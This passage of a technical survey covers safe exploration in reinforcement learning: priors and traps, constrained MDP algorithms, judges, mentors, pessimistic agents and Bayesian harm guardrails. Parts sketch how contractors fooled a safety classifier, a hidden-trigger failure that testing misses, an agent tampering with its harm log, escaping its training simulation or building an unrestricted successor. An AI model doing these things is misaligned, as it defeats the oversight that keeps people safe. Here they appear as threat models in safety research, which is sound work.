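At the start, trying the short cut once has an expected value of at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the usual route. The 0.45 is the value if the attempt fails and the robot returns to the usual route. If the robot finds the short cut closed at step 100, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another attempt would then be worth at most about 0.455, so the robot stops trying. This avoids risks that offer so little expected gain, but the robot may miss a short cut that opens later.

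In the two-door problem, suppose the robot's prior gives a 99% probability that door a is safe, so it opens a. If a really is safe in 99% of such buildings, the average risk is 1%, far below one half. But in a building where a is the trap, the robot is certain to fall. A good prior can therefore make catastrophe rare on average without meeting the zero-catastrophe criterion, which requires a low risk in every environment considered. A designer can meet the criterion by excluding the environments where a is the trap, but this relies on knowledge the agent didn't get by exploring.

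The prior matters more when there are traps. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proves that if a single policy's average reward approaches the best possible in every environment in a class, then the Bayesian agent's does too, as long as its prior gives each of those environments positive probability. The exact probabilities don't matter in the long run. No policy does well in both of Kosoy's environments, so the result doesn't apply to them, and the door the robot opens depends on the prior.

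A bad prior can make an agent far too timid. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent thinks that departing from a particular policy will probably lead to hell. As long as that policy keeps earning enough, the agent never departs from it and so never discovers its mistake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that Bayesian agents can have this problem whenever the environments they consider include some they can't recover from.

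A bad prior can also make an agent reckless. In a simulated choice between two options, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gave Bayesian agents a prior of 0.01 where 0.99 would have been correct, so they treated the world as mostly safe. They repeatedly chose the high-reward option that contained a trap and had high catastrophe rates. An agent that prepared for both cases, instead of assigning a probability to the world being safe, avoided this.

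In reply to Wei Dai, Cohen pointed out that almost any policy is optimal under some prior, so knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal doesn't help much in predicting how much it will explore. He thought such an agent would strike a better balance between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, though not necessarily the right balance. He also thought it would still benefit from something like a parent.

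### What the proofs leave possible

These results don't rule out all safe learning. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theorem under the same post, agreed that an agent can't explore with zero violations unless it has a mentor who already avoids them. But he thought an agent with a good model of the world could still explore where it is unsure of the reward and confident that nothing will go permanently wrong. He gave the example of trying new foods, which he may not like but is quite confident won't poison him. For the robot, this could mean trying a new parcel rack but not an unmarked door. The agent needs a basis for that confidence, which it lacks in Kosoy's example.

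Another commenter asked which weaker guarantees would still be useful. Cohen didn't think there was a really good answer and suggested only having the agent match a mentor, as an agent in the same paper does. Ebtekar and Cohen also conclude that an agent in fully general environments can't guarantee safety without some outside guidance. But Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, even an agent with a mentor is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if it rarely asks for help.

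## Safety from prior knowledge and from consulting the judge before acting

The robot facing two unmarked doors has to guess because nothing it knows favours either one. A designer can prevent this without putting a mentor in the building. The robot could start out knowing one safe action or a whole safe policy. It could also know which rule it must keep and enough about the building to predict which actions would break that rule. Alternatively, the judge could evaluate the robot's behaviour in hypothetical situations before its first delivery.

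### From one safe action to many

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study a learner that must respect an unknown limit on every round. They point out that this is impossible unless the learner starts with some actions that are safe whatever the limit is. After each action, the learner gets a noisy measurement of how close it came to the limit. Their algorithm keeps every version of the limit that fits the measurements so far and takes only actions that all these versions allow. As the measurements rule versions out, more actions qualify.

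Suppose the plinth shakes in proportion to the robot's speed, and the vase falls if the shaking exceeds 10 units. The robot knows that a speed of 1 is safe. A few slow crossings show that each unit of speed adds between 1 and 2 units of shaking, so any speed up to 5 is safe. Once the robot has narrowed that range to 1.2 to 1.25, it can safely move at speeds up to 8. For linear constraints like this one, Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm has regret of order √T.

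The method works here because a slow crossing gives information about a fast one. Riding the lift gives no information about the lobby, so a robot that knows only that the lift is safe may never discover a better option. Sridharan and Yoo prove that if safe actions reveal too little about better ones, no safe algorithm can bring its average regret to zero.

Knowing the constraint isn't enough, because the robot can know from the start that it must never break a vase without knowing which speeds break vases. If it also knows how its actions affect the building, it can work out a safe policy before it moves. Liu and colleagues list an earlier algorithm for the opposite case, where the effects of actions on the state are known but the costs have to be learned. It stays within its safety limit, and its regret over T steps is of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million steps, ignoring constants.

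### A known safe policy, or only the knowledge that one exists

Liu and colleagues give one algorithm for zero violation and one for bounded violation, which allows a direct comparison. Both algorithms must keep an episode's expected cost below a limit τ. As before, this restricts the expected number of broken vases, not the actual number.

To avoid any violation, the learner must know a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost c⁰ is below τ. It repeats this policy at first and inflates every cost estimate by a margin for error, which shrinks like 1/√n after n visits to the same state and action. Once the safe policy's inflated cost falls below the midpoint between c⁰ and τ, the learner chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose inflated cost is at most τ. It overestimates rewards for less familiar states and actions to encourage exploration.

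For bounded violation, the learner needs to know only that some policy has an expected cost of c⁰, not which one. It deliberately underestimates costs, so it may try policies that exceed the limit. To compensate, it starts with a tighter limit than τ and gradually relaxes it, so that the gap at episode k is roughly proportional to 1/√k. It also penalizes cost, with a weight that increases whenever the estimated cost exceeds the tightened limit.

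| | Zero violation | Bounded violation |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner must know | A strictly safe policy and its expected cost | The expected cost of some strictly safe policy |
| Early episodes | Repeats the safe policy | May exceed the limit |
| Total excess cost over K episodes | 0 | At most a constant |
| Regret over K episodes | Order √K / (τ − c⁰) | Order √K / (τ − c⁰) |

In the prediction problems, permitting a few mistakes saved hundreds of questions. Here, permitting violations doesn't improve the order of regret, but it reduces the prior knowledge and computation the learner needs.

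The constant can also be very large, because it grows with the length of a learning period that lasts on the order of H⁴S³A/(τ − c⁰)² episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With ten steps, five states, two actions and a gap of 0.5 between τ and c⁰, the learning period is ten million episodes, ignoring logarithmic and constant factors.

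Neither algorithm is well suited to real catastrophes. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that any positive limit permits some violations, and that "never" means a limit of exactly zero. But no policy has an expected cost below zero, so a limit of zero leaves no strictly safe policy to start from.

A tiny limit causes nearly the same problem. Suppose the owner wants at most a 1% chance of any broken vase in 10,000 deliveries, each of which is an episode. A limit of one in a million per delivery achieves this, as long as the robot's estimates are right. The gap τ − c⁰ is then at most one in a million, so the term √K / (τ − c⁰) in the regret bound is at least 100 million, although the robot's total regret can't exceed 10,000. The safety guarantee still holds, but the regret bound is too large to be useful, and the robot may repeat its safe policy for the whole run.

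### What a small margin costs

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) extends both kinds of result to rewards that can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Its measure of violation counts only the amounts above the limit, so episodes below the limit don't offset them.

If the learner knows a strictly safe policy, the algorithm randomly chooses between that policy and a new one in each episode. Suppose the limit is 0.1 broken vases per delivery, the safe policy breaks 0.02 on average, and the new policy might break one every time. The robot then follows the safe policy with probability 92% and the new one with probability 8%, so the expected number of broken vases per delivery is at most 0.92 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 1, or about 0.1. This satisfies the constraint from the first delivery, but on that delivery the robot still has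 an 8% chance of following a new policy that may be certain to break a vase.

If the only prior knowledge is that a strictly safe policy exists, the algorithm first searches for one and may exceed the limit during the search. The total excess is at most a constant that grows as 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the largest margin by which any policy stays below the limit. If ρ is 0.1, 1/ρ⁴ is 10,000.

A designer's known safe policy may have a margin, d, much smaller than ρ, the margin of the safest policy available. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses the known policy to search safely for one with a margin of at least ρ/2, then switches to that policy as its fallback. Its regret is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ). With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, this is 11,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with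 100,000 if the algorithm kept the original fallback.

They also prove that no algorithm that satisfies the constraints in every episode can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The proof uses pairs of environments that look alike for most of the run. In one pair, an attractive action has an expected cost exactly at the limit in the first environment and slightly above it in the second. A learner that has to be safe in both must hold back from that action in both, even though the first allows it.

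*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) addresses learners without a known safe policy. It tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks no faster than the learner's errors, which keeps the total excess nearly constant, again without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones. It also guarantees that the latest policy approaches the best one, whereas some earlier guarantees covered only an average over all the policies used. The regret is of order T^(5/6), or 100,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), all violations occur in an initial phase, while the learner looks for a safe policy.

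Other researchers apply the limit to each step, so a safe step can't offset an unsafe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) assumes that every state has a safe action, but the learner doesn't know which one it is. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) assumes only that a safe policy, unknown to the learner, exists from the starting state. It aims for total violation that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, which doesn't bound the number of catastrophes.

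### A cautious policy as a fallback

In practice, a safe policy often comes from a simulator or old data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy as a fallback, much as Goodall and Belardinelli use their backup policy. The fallback takes over when the agent's next action could push the total cost over the safety budget, where the total is the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come.

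The agent does its riskier exploring in a learned model of the world. A simulated run ends as soon as control would have switched to the cautious policy, and the agent gets that policy's expected reward from that point on. This gives the agent a reason to find safe behavior that earns more than the cautious policy would. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within budget in every episode, and that regret is sublinear.

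Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its safety constraint throughout training and ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward. The guarantee assumes that the cautious policy is safe on the real car as well as in the simulator, and that the car is reset after each episode. They leave learning from a single run without resets to future work.

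### Letting the judge look first

A designer who has no safe policy may still be able to consult the judge before the robot starts. Christiano's procedure does this before every real episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show the judge the transcripts.
2. If the judge finds a catastrophe, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again.
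3. If the judge finds none, let the agent begin the real episode.

The real environment is one of those in the search, so an agent that gets through the search can't cause a catastrophe in the episode that follows. (If the agent sometimes acts at random, the search has to cover its random choices too.)

The search must also end, and a mistake bound ensures this because each catastrophic transcript is a mistake from which the agent learns. With a bound of M, the search can find at most M catastrophes, all of them simulated. The robot with 1,024 possible cut-off weights would break at most ten simulated vases and no real ones.

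When the agent consults a judge before acting, the judge has to supply the knowledge the agent lacks. A judge who knows which grip suits each vase can reject a bad grip before the robot tries it. But if the judge doesn't know which of two doors leads to the stairwell, they have no grounds for rejecting either choice, and the robot still has to guess.

The other difficulty is the size of the search. If the robot can receive any of ten observations at each step, an episode of 20 steps has 10^20 possible sequences of observations. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years, and each extra step would multiply the time by ten.

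Christiano therefore suggests replacing the full search with adversarial training. A second agent plays the part of the environment and tries to make the first one fail. It gets a reward of +1 for a catastrophic transcript and −1 for any other. Before each real episode, the two play until they complete N games in a row without a catastrophe. Whenever the adversary wins a game, both agents train on the result.

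This approach gives up the proof. If the adversary has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a failure in each game, a flawed agent still has a 37% chance of getting through a thousand games without a failure being found. If the adversary never produces a certain kind of situation, more games won't reveal failures there. Christiano thought the approach had serious problems and wouldn't work on its own.

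### Carey's version with separate phases

Ryan Carey's *Online Learning 2*, which describes an idea of Jessica Taylor's, examines how much testing an agent needs if catastrophes are harmless during testing. The learner chooses among a fixed set of policies, which Carey treats as the options in a bandit problem. During exploration, it may pick catastrophic policies, because the catastrophes are simulated or because human overseers only assess what would have happened. It then commits to one policy for deployment, and that policy must almost always avoid catastrophe. Carey assumes that at least one policy carries no risk.

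Testing on ordinary inputs is slow when catastrophes are rare. If a policy fails on one input in a million, the learner needs about a million samples to see one failure. Carey instead has the learner draw inputs from its own guess about where the policy is likely to fail. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning it gives each dangerous input at least a fixed fraction, 1/a, of its true share of the risk.

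The number of samples then depends on *a* rather than on how rarely catastrophes occur in normal use. Carey's bound grows as *a*², so an *a* of 100 contributes a factor of 10,000. Taylor commented that the square was almost certainly unnecessary.

Carey acknowledges that a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and every input may be very hard to find. The method also assumes that the learner knows which inputs it will meet in deployment and that the AI system cannot escape from its training simulation. If it can escape, failures in the exploration phase are no longer harmless.

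### Two experiments with human judges

In *Trial without Error*, a 2017 study of Atari games, Saunders and colleagues had a person judge the agent's actions before they took effect. For about four hours, the person blocked each catastrophic action and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for the attempt. The researchers then trained a classifier on the person's decisions and used it to block catastrophic actions for the rest of the agent's training.

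In Pong and Space Invaders, where catastrophes were simple to recognise, blocking prevented all of them without harming the agent's learning. An agent that received penalties but no blocking kept causing catastrophes because it forgot how to avoid them. In Road Runner, blocking reduced catastrophes but didn't eliminate them, and the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. Saunders and colleagues concluded that more complex environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour.

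Redwood Research's *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) tested a classifier against people trying to fool it. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one, and any new injury in that sentence counted as a "catastrophe". The researchers did not change the language model. They trained the classifier to reject unsafe sentences, and the model kept writing new sentences until the classifier accepted one.

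Ziegler, the study's first author, described the attacks in Filan's interview. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury and watched the classifier's score to see whether they were getting closer to fooling it. The team also had the language model GPT-3 rewrite existing examples, and people checked the ones the classifier missed. Because a classifier that rejects everything is perfectly safe, the team also asked people to rate the quality of the accepted sentences. They found that a strict filter hardly reduced quality.

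Without a filter, about 2.4% of the model's sentences introduced an injury. A classifier with no adversarial training reduced this to about 0.003%, close to the limit of what the team could measure. Adversarial training did not measurably improve that figure, but it increased the time contractors needed to find a failure from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool that helped them search, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

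Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for much higher reliability and had probably made little progress against some other kinds of attack. Even at a rate of 0.003%, 100,000 sentences have only about a 5% chance of containing no injury.

Some failures may be almost impossible to find by testing. The study gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when a numerical code computed from its input begins with 80 zeros. Random testing would need about 10^24 inputs to find one that triggers the failure.

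*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines human judges with a known safe policy. The method improves a language model by making small random changes to it and asking people to compare the responses. The changed versions could be harmful, so the safety requirement covers them too. People also judge whether individual responses are acceptable, and the method uses these judgments to estimate how far the model is from the safety limit and to keep each update small enough not to cross it.

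In a language-model experiment, the method stayed within its limits throughout training, while a standard method repeatedly crossed them but came closer to the best reward. The guarantee holds only if the starting model is already safe by some margin. It again limits average harm, not the number of harmful responses. It may also require a huge number of human judgements. Chen and colleagues' bound is about a trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms, for a policy with only ten adjustable parameters and an error tolerance of 0.1, and language models have billions of parameters.

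## Safety from a mentor for learners that weigh hypotheses

A mentor who is available during the run only has to deal with the situations that come up, whereas a judge who checks the agent in advance has to foresee them. The mentor also needs to know only one safe action in each situation, unlike the person who blocked moves in the Atari games, who had to recognise every dangerous action.

The agent still has to decide when to ask. Bayesian agents can base this decision on their own uncertainty about the environment.

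### Delegating when in doubt

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. If the mentor never enters traps, any action the mentor might take is safe, so the agent can learn about danger by watching the mentor.

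The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still on its list. If any of them implies that the mentor would never take this action here, the agent delegates the step to the mentor. Otherwise it acts.
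3. It updates the probabilities using what it observes, including the mentor's choice if it delegated.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis it drew, it spends the rest of the interval taking actions that all remaining hypotheses allow, and delegates when there are none.

No learner can solve the problem of the two unmarked doors alone, but a robot can solve it by delegating once to a mentor who always opens the safe door. Suppose the robot samples the hypothesis that door a is safe. Under the other hypothesis, the mentor would never open a, so the robot delegates. The mentor opens a, which rules out the other hypothesis, and the robot needs no more help.

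Kosoy requires the mentor to be "ε-sane". Such a mentor never takes an action that reduces the best achievable long-run value, and in every state it has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The first condition protects only against traps, so both the mentor and the agent may break replaceable vases. The second condition is fairly weak, since ε can be small.

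The agent learns something from each delegation, because the remaining hypotheses differ on what the mentor might do. Kosoy shows that the expected information gain per delegation is at least of order ηε. The agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηε). With ten hypotheses, η = 0.1% and ε = 10%, this bound is about 23,000 delegations, ignoring constants.

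As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, step 2 blocks every action that the mentor would never take. The agent may fall into a trap if misleading observations make it discard the true hypothesis in step 4. Each time the agent discards hypotheses, the probability that the true one is below the threshold is at most η, and it can do so at most N − 1 times. The total risk is therefore at most η(N − 1), or 0.9% in the example, however long the agent runs.

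This figure is an average over the ten hypotheses. A bound that holds for each of them, as the zero-catastrophe criterion requires, is N times as high, or 9%. Lowering η reduces this bound but raises the bound on delegations in proportion. If the agent never discarded hypotheses, one far-fetched hypothesis could keep it from ever taking a useful action on its own.

Kosoy states the final bounds in terms of the discount factor γ, which says how much each reward counts compared with the one before. Roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter to the agent. As γ approaches 1, Kosoy lowers η in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and lengthens the intervals. Total regret from the start is then of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants:

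| γ | Steps that matter | Total regret | Regret per step | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.99999999 | 100 million | 1 million | 0.01 | 100 |

This is sublinear regret from the start in an environment with traps, and the risk of a trap also goes to zero as γ approaches 1. But the designer has to build a different agent for each γ, and the constant factor in the regret bound is large and grows as N^(3/2). With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 10% and a modest loss from recoverable errors, the factor is about 86. The bound on regret per step then falls to 0.1 only when the effective horizon reaches about 550 billion steps.

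### Catastrophes the mentor cannot prevent

In an earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy called a similar condition on the mentor unrealistic for humans. The condition assumes that the mentor can already avoid any catastrophe, so it doesn't suit an AI system meant to prevent catastrophes that people can't.

Kosoy later relaxed the condition by dividing states into safe states and dangerous states, in which a catastrophe is pending. In a dangerous state, the mentor may let a catastrophe happen with a small probability at each step. The mentor must be fully sane only after the danger is over.

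Suppose gas is leaking, and a 30-digit binary code shuts it off. The mentor doesn't know the code but can recognise it once someone has typed it. The mentor would need on the order of a billion steps to find it by typing digits at random. The robot has a short list of candidate codes, so it can type each one and let the mentor decide whether to confirm it.

In Kosoy's version of this example, the code has n digits and the chance of an explosion is about n^(−5) per step, or one in 24 million for 30 digits. As n grows, the mentor alone becomes almost certain to fail, while the agent's risk goes to zero. However, the proven bound on the agent's risk shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, this is 43% for 30 digits and 10% for 10,000.

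These results don't extend to every environment. In *Why DRL doesn't work for arbitrary environments*, Kosoy gives two hypotheses that no agent can learn to tell apart in time, even with a sane mentor, because after a certain action it is too late to do anything. Requiring the mentor to avoid small losses in the distant future might help, but Kosoy thought this might be too demanding.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

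Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers a countable set of world-models in which the next observation and reward may depend on the whole history, so the environment need not be an MDP. It also keeps probabilities for a countable set of models of the mentor.

The designer chooses a number β between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent selects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest expected future reward across the selected models. The agent finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

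Suppose the robot has three world-models and two plans, with these values:

| World-model | Probability | Cross the lobby | Take the lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes are sound | 90% | 1 | 0.8 |
| The lobby floor collapses | 8% | 0 | 0.8 |
| The lift cable snaps | 2% | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent would cross the lobby, because that plan has an average value of 0.92, compared with 0.784 for the lift. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic robot keeps the first two models. Its worst-case value is 0 for the lobby and 0.8 for the lift, so it takes the lift. With β = 0.99, it keeps all three models. Both plans then have a worst-case value of 0, so it defers to the mentor.

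The agent also defers when the mentor might do much better. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its current beliefs and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds the best pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. Suppose β = 0.95, the robot is sure the mentor would cross the lobby, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2. The robot then defers about 9% of the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero in the long run.

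### Never the first to cause it

The safety result is called the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Take an event E that a computer can recognise within the time and memory limits that define the set of world-models. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / w_E,

the following holds at every step of an unbounded run: if E has never happened before, it doesn't happen now unless the mentor chooses the action. Here w_E is the prior probability of a particular world-model, which copies the true environment until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

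The proof depends on the gloomy copy of the true model. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. The true model's probability is unlikely to fall far below its starting value, so if β is high enough, the gloomy copy probably stays among the leading models until E happens. While it does, any plan that would cause E at once has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent prefers any plan with a higher value, and defers to the mentor if there is none.

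To get a failure probability of δ, the designer sets 1 − β to δ × w_E. If w_E is one in a thousand and δ is 1%, β has to be 99.999%. If w_E is instead one in a billion, 1 − β has to be a million times smaller. The designer therefore needs some idea of how complicated the event is, because complicated events usually have a smaller w_E. Cohen has said that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human.

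The guarantee applies to one event at a time. The designer fixes E and then chooses β to suit it. If there are a hundred catastrophes, each with a failure probability of 1%, the theorem alone still allows the agent to be almost certain to cause at least one of them. To keep the sum of these probabilities at 1%, they must average 0.01%.

The guarantee also covers only the action that completes the event. Taking an action that makes E likely ten steps later is a different event, which may be harder for a computer to recognise and so may require a higher β.

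### After the mentor has caused it

Once E has happened, the theorem no longer restricts the agent. The gloomy copy of the truth predicts that all later rewards will be 0, so the next positive reward refutes it. If the mentor breaks a vase on the first day, the theorem allows the robot to break one on every later delivery. A designer can treat a second broken vase as a separate event, but that event needs its own high enough β, as does a third broken vase.

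Ebtekar and Cohen say more about repeated events. In their design, real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a reward of −L, for some large L, as possible. It normally maximises expected reward, but gives control to a mentor if the best expected value falls to −1 or below. It also lets a mentor take over at random times so that it can learn.

Each world-model the agent considers has a twin that agrees with it until E happens and then gives reward −L forever. Each twin fits the past as well as its original, so the twins together keep at least a fixed share of the agent's belief. If that share is 0.1% and L is 2,000, the value of causing E is at most 0.999 − 2, or about −1, and the agent won't cause it. Unlucky observations can't reduce the share, so the result has no failure probability δ. If L is large enough for the event, the agent's own optimising policy is never the first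 to cause it.

For later occurrences, let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. The agent can cause the nth occurrence only if

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L × 2^(−K − C),

where C is a constant. If the right-hand side is 1,000, the agent can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences. The mentors must have caused all of those. From the 37th on, the theorem gives no protection. This is almost the reverse of the bounded-catastrophe criterion, which permits a few early catastrophes and none later.

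The agent does about as well as its best mentor would from the same position on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. It needs a lot of help from mentors to do this. With a discount factor of 0.99, random exploration alone gives a mentor control of about a quarter of the steps near the billionth step and about 4% near the trillionth.

### Mentee and its experiment

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues proposed in their paper on curiosity, maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, without pessimism. It leaves all exploration to the mentor, deferring with a probability that rises with how much it expects to learn from watching. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so the probability of deferring eventually goes to zero. Its expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's.

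Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on the grid where the three curious agents fell into traps. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee considered 15 possible rules for the mentor's behaviour on each square, one for each non-empty set of the four directions.

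Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the three curious agents and more than the mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% (± 2.5 percentage points) of its steps. This shows that an agent can outperform a safe but aimless mentor with little help. But 20 runs are too few to establish a low risk, since even that many runs without a fall would be compatible with a risk of up to 14% per run, at 95% confidence.

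Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts on its own, it may generalise badly and destroy itself, because nothing makes it avoid actions whose effects it has misjudged. The pessimistic agent addresses this problem.

### A bound on the harm from each decision

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar kind of pessimism without a mentor. Its guardrail rejects any action an agent proposes if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit.

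The problem resembles that of a committee whose members have different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct member sees. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, it can't underestimate the danger. A Bayesian version can ignore members whose theories have become implausible.

The guardrail ranks theories by probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the true theory starts with probability p, and α is less than δ × p. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of harm among the kept theories is at least the true probability of harm, for every action at every step. The data need not be independent. For example, if p =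 1% and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.0005.

They tested this on a simulated choice among ten options, with 1,024 hypotheses about the rewards. A reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the episode, so the most attractive options were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting, each lasting at most 25 steps.

The guardrail rejected almost everything when α was close to 0, and both deaths and rewards were low. It rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, a guarantee with δ = 5% requires an α below 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

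The guardrail can help prevent tampering with the record of harm. As long as the robot's log of broken vases is accurate, no evidence can distinguish the theory that harm means a broken vase from the theory that harm means a logged one. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories. If the broken-vase theory also counts tampering with the log as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

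### From one decision to a lifetime

The guardrail limits the risk of each decision, but the risks add up over many decisions. In Bengio and colleagues' experiment, there were many deaths when the guardrail allowed a 10% risk per action, even when it was given the true theory. At that limit, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps can reach 93%.

The designer can get a lifetime bound by lowering the limit over time. Suppose the limit at step t is 0.01/(t(t + 1)), as in the schedule for an unbounded run, and δ is 1%. The limits add up to at most 1%, and the probability that the estimates are ever too low is also at most 1%. The total risk is therefore at most 2%, which meets the zero-catastrophe criterion.

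But by the thousandth step, the guardrail has to reject an action if any theory it has kept gives a risk above one in a hundred million. Few useful actions are likely to pass. In the experiment, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every option, but a surgical robot couldn't safely stop that way.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers the whole run at once. The main uncertainty is whether the true model keeps enough probability, so the risk doesn't start over at each step. The theorem still leaves a gap, because they define an event as ending with an action, before the environment responds.

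Suppose a fast crossing breaks a vase one time in ten, and E is "the history shows a broken vase". The robot can cross quickly and break the vase, but E happens only with the next action, so the theorem ensures only that the mentor probably chooses that action. Although the vase is already broken by then, Ebtekar and Cohen present this handover as a benefit because the mentor can shut the agent down.

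To protect the vase, E has to be something like "the robot takes an action with at least a 0.1% chance of breaking a vase". A robot that runs a 0.05% risk on each delivery never causes this event, but has less than a 1% chance of making 10,000 deliveries without breaking a vase. Its pessimism may still discourage such risks, but the theorem for this event doesn't rule them out.

### Is the truth among the hypotheses?

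Kosoy, Cohen and Hutter, and Bengio and colleagues all assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses and starts with a positive probability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned 2026 draft, argues that the harm bound guarantees nothing if the true environment is missing, and that checking whether it is included is as hard as the original safety problem. The draft also points out that the proofs need a countable set of theories and a well-defined notion of harm. The forum LessWrong rejected the draft automatically under a rule against text written by language models.

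Bengio and colleagues state these conditions, so the criticism doesn't reveal an error. The charge of circularity is too strong, because a designer can include the correct theory without knowing which one it is. Cohen and Hutter suggest using all world-models whose probabilities a computer can approximate in a certain sense, a class they consider broad enough to make the assumption harmless.

With such a broad set, the true hypothesis may start with a tiny probability. If that probability is 2^(−100) and δ is 1%, α has to be below about 10^(−32). The guardrail would then have to take extremely far-fetched theories into account, some of which would probably predict harm from almost any action.

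An agent that is part of the world it models faces a deeper difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that its models have to fit inside its environment. A complete model of the building would include the robot's own computer, which has to store the model. The agent can use a simplified model, but these theorems don't show how much safety it loses.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make a more limited claim. They measure danger by what an ideal Bayesian would expect given the available data, and exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Their claim therefore doesn't require predictions to match the truth, but a hazard the data don't reveal can still cause a catastrophe.

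Ebtekar and Cohen's safety proof doesn't assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, because the twins keep their share of the agent's belief in any environment. Only the proofs that the agent performs well and seldom needs a mentor for safety use that assumption.

### Is the mentor still safe after the agent has acted?

A mentor who is safe when working alone may not be safe when taking over from an agent. Cohen and Hutter give an example of this, although they use it to make a different point. A mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the pessimistic agent learns to favour heads. Let E be the event that an outside observer becomes 99% sure that the choices are biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, E would have a small chance of ever happening. With the agent involved, E is certain to happen, whatever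 β is.

If β is high enough for the theorem to cover E, the agent probably isn't the first to cause it. The mentor must then be the one who first causes it, with an ordinary fair toss, after the agent has brought the record within one toss of E. If E were a catastrophe, it would have happened even though both the agent and the mentor behaved as promised.

The same could happen if an agent builds a complicated machine that the mentor doesn't understand and then hands control to the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe when they inherit the results of other policies' actions. They also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks the same restrictions and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

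### Can anyone compute it?

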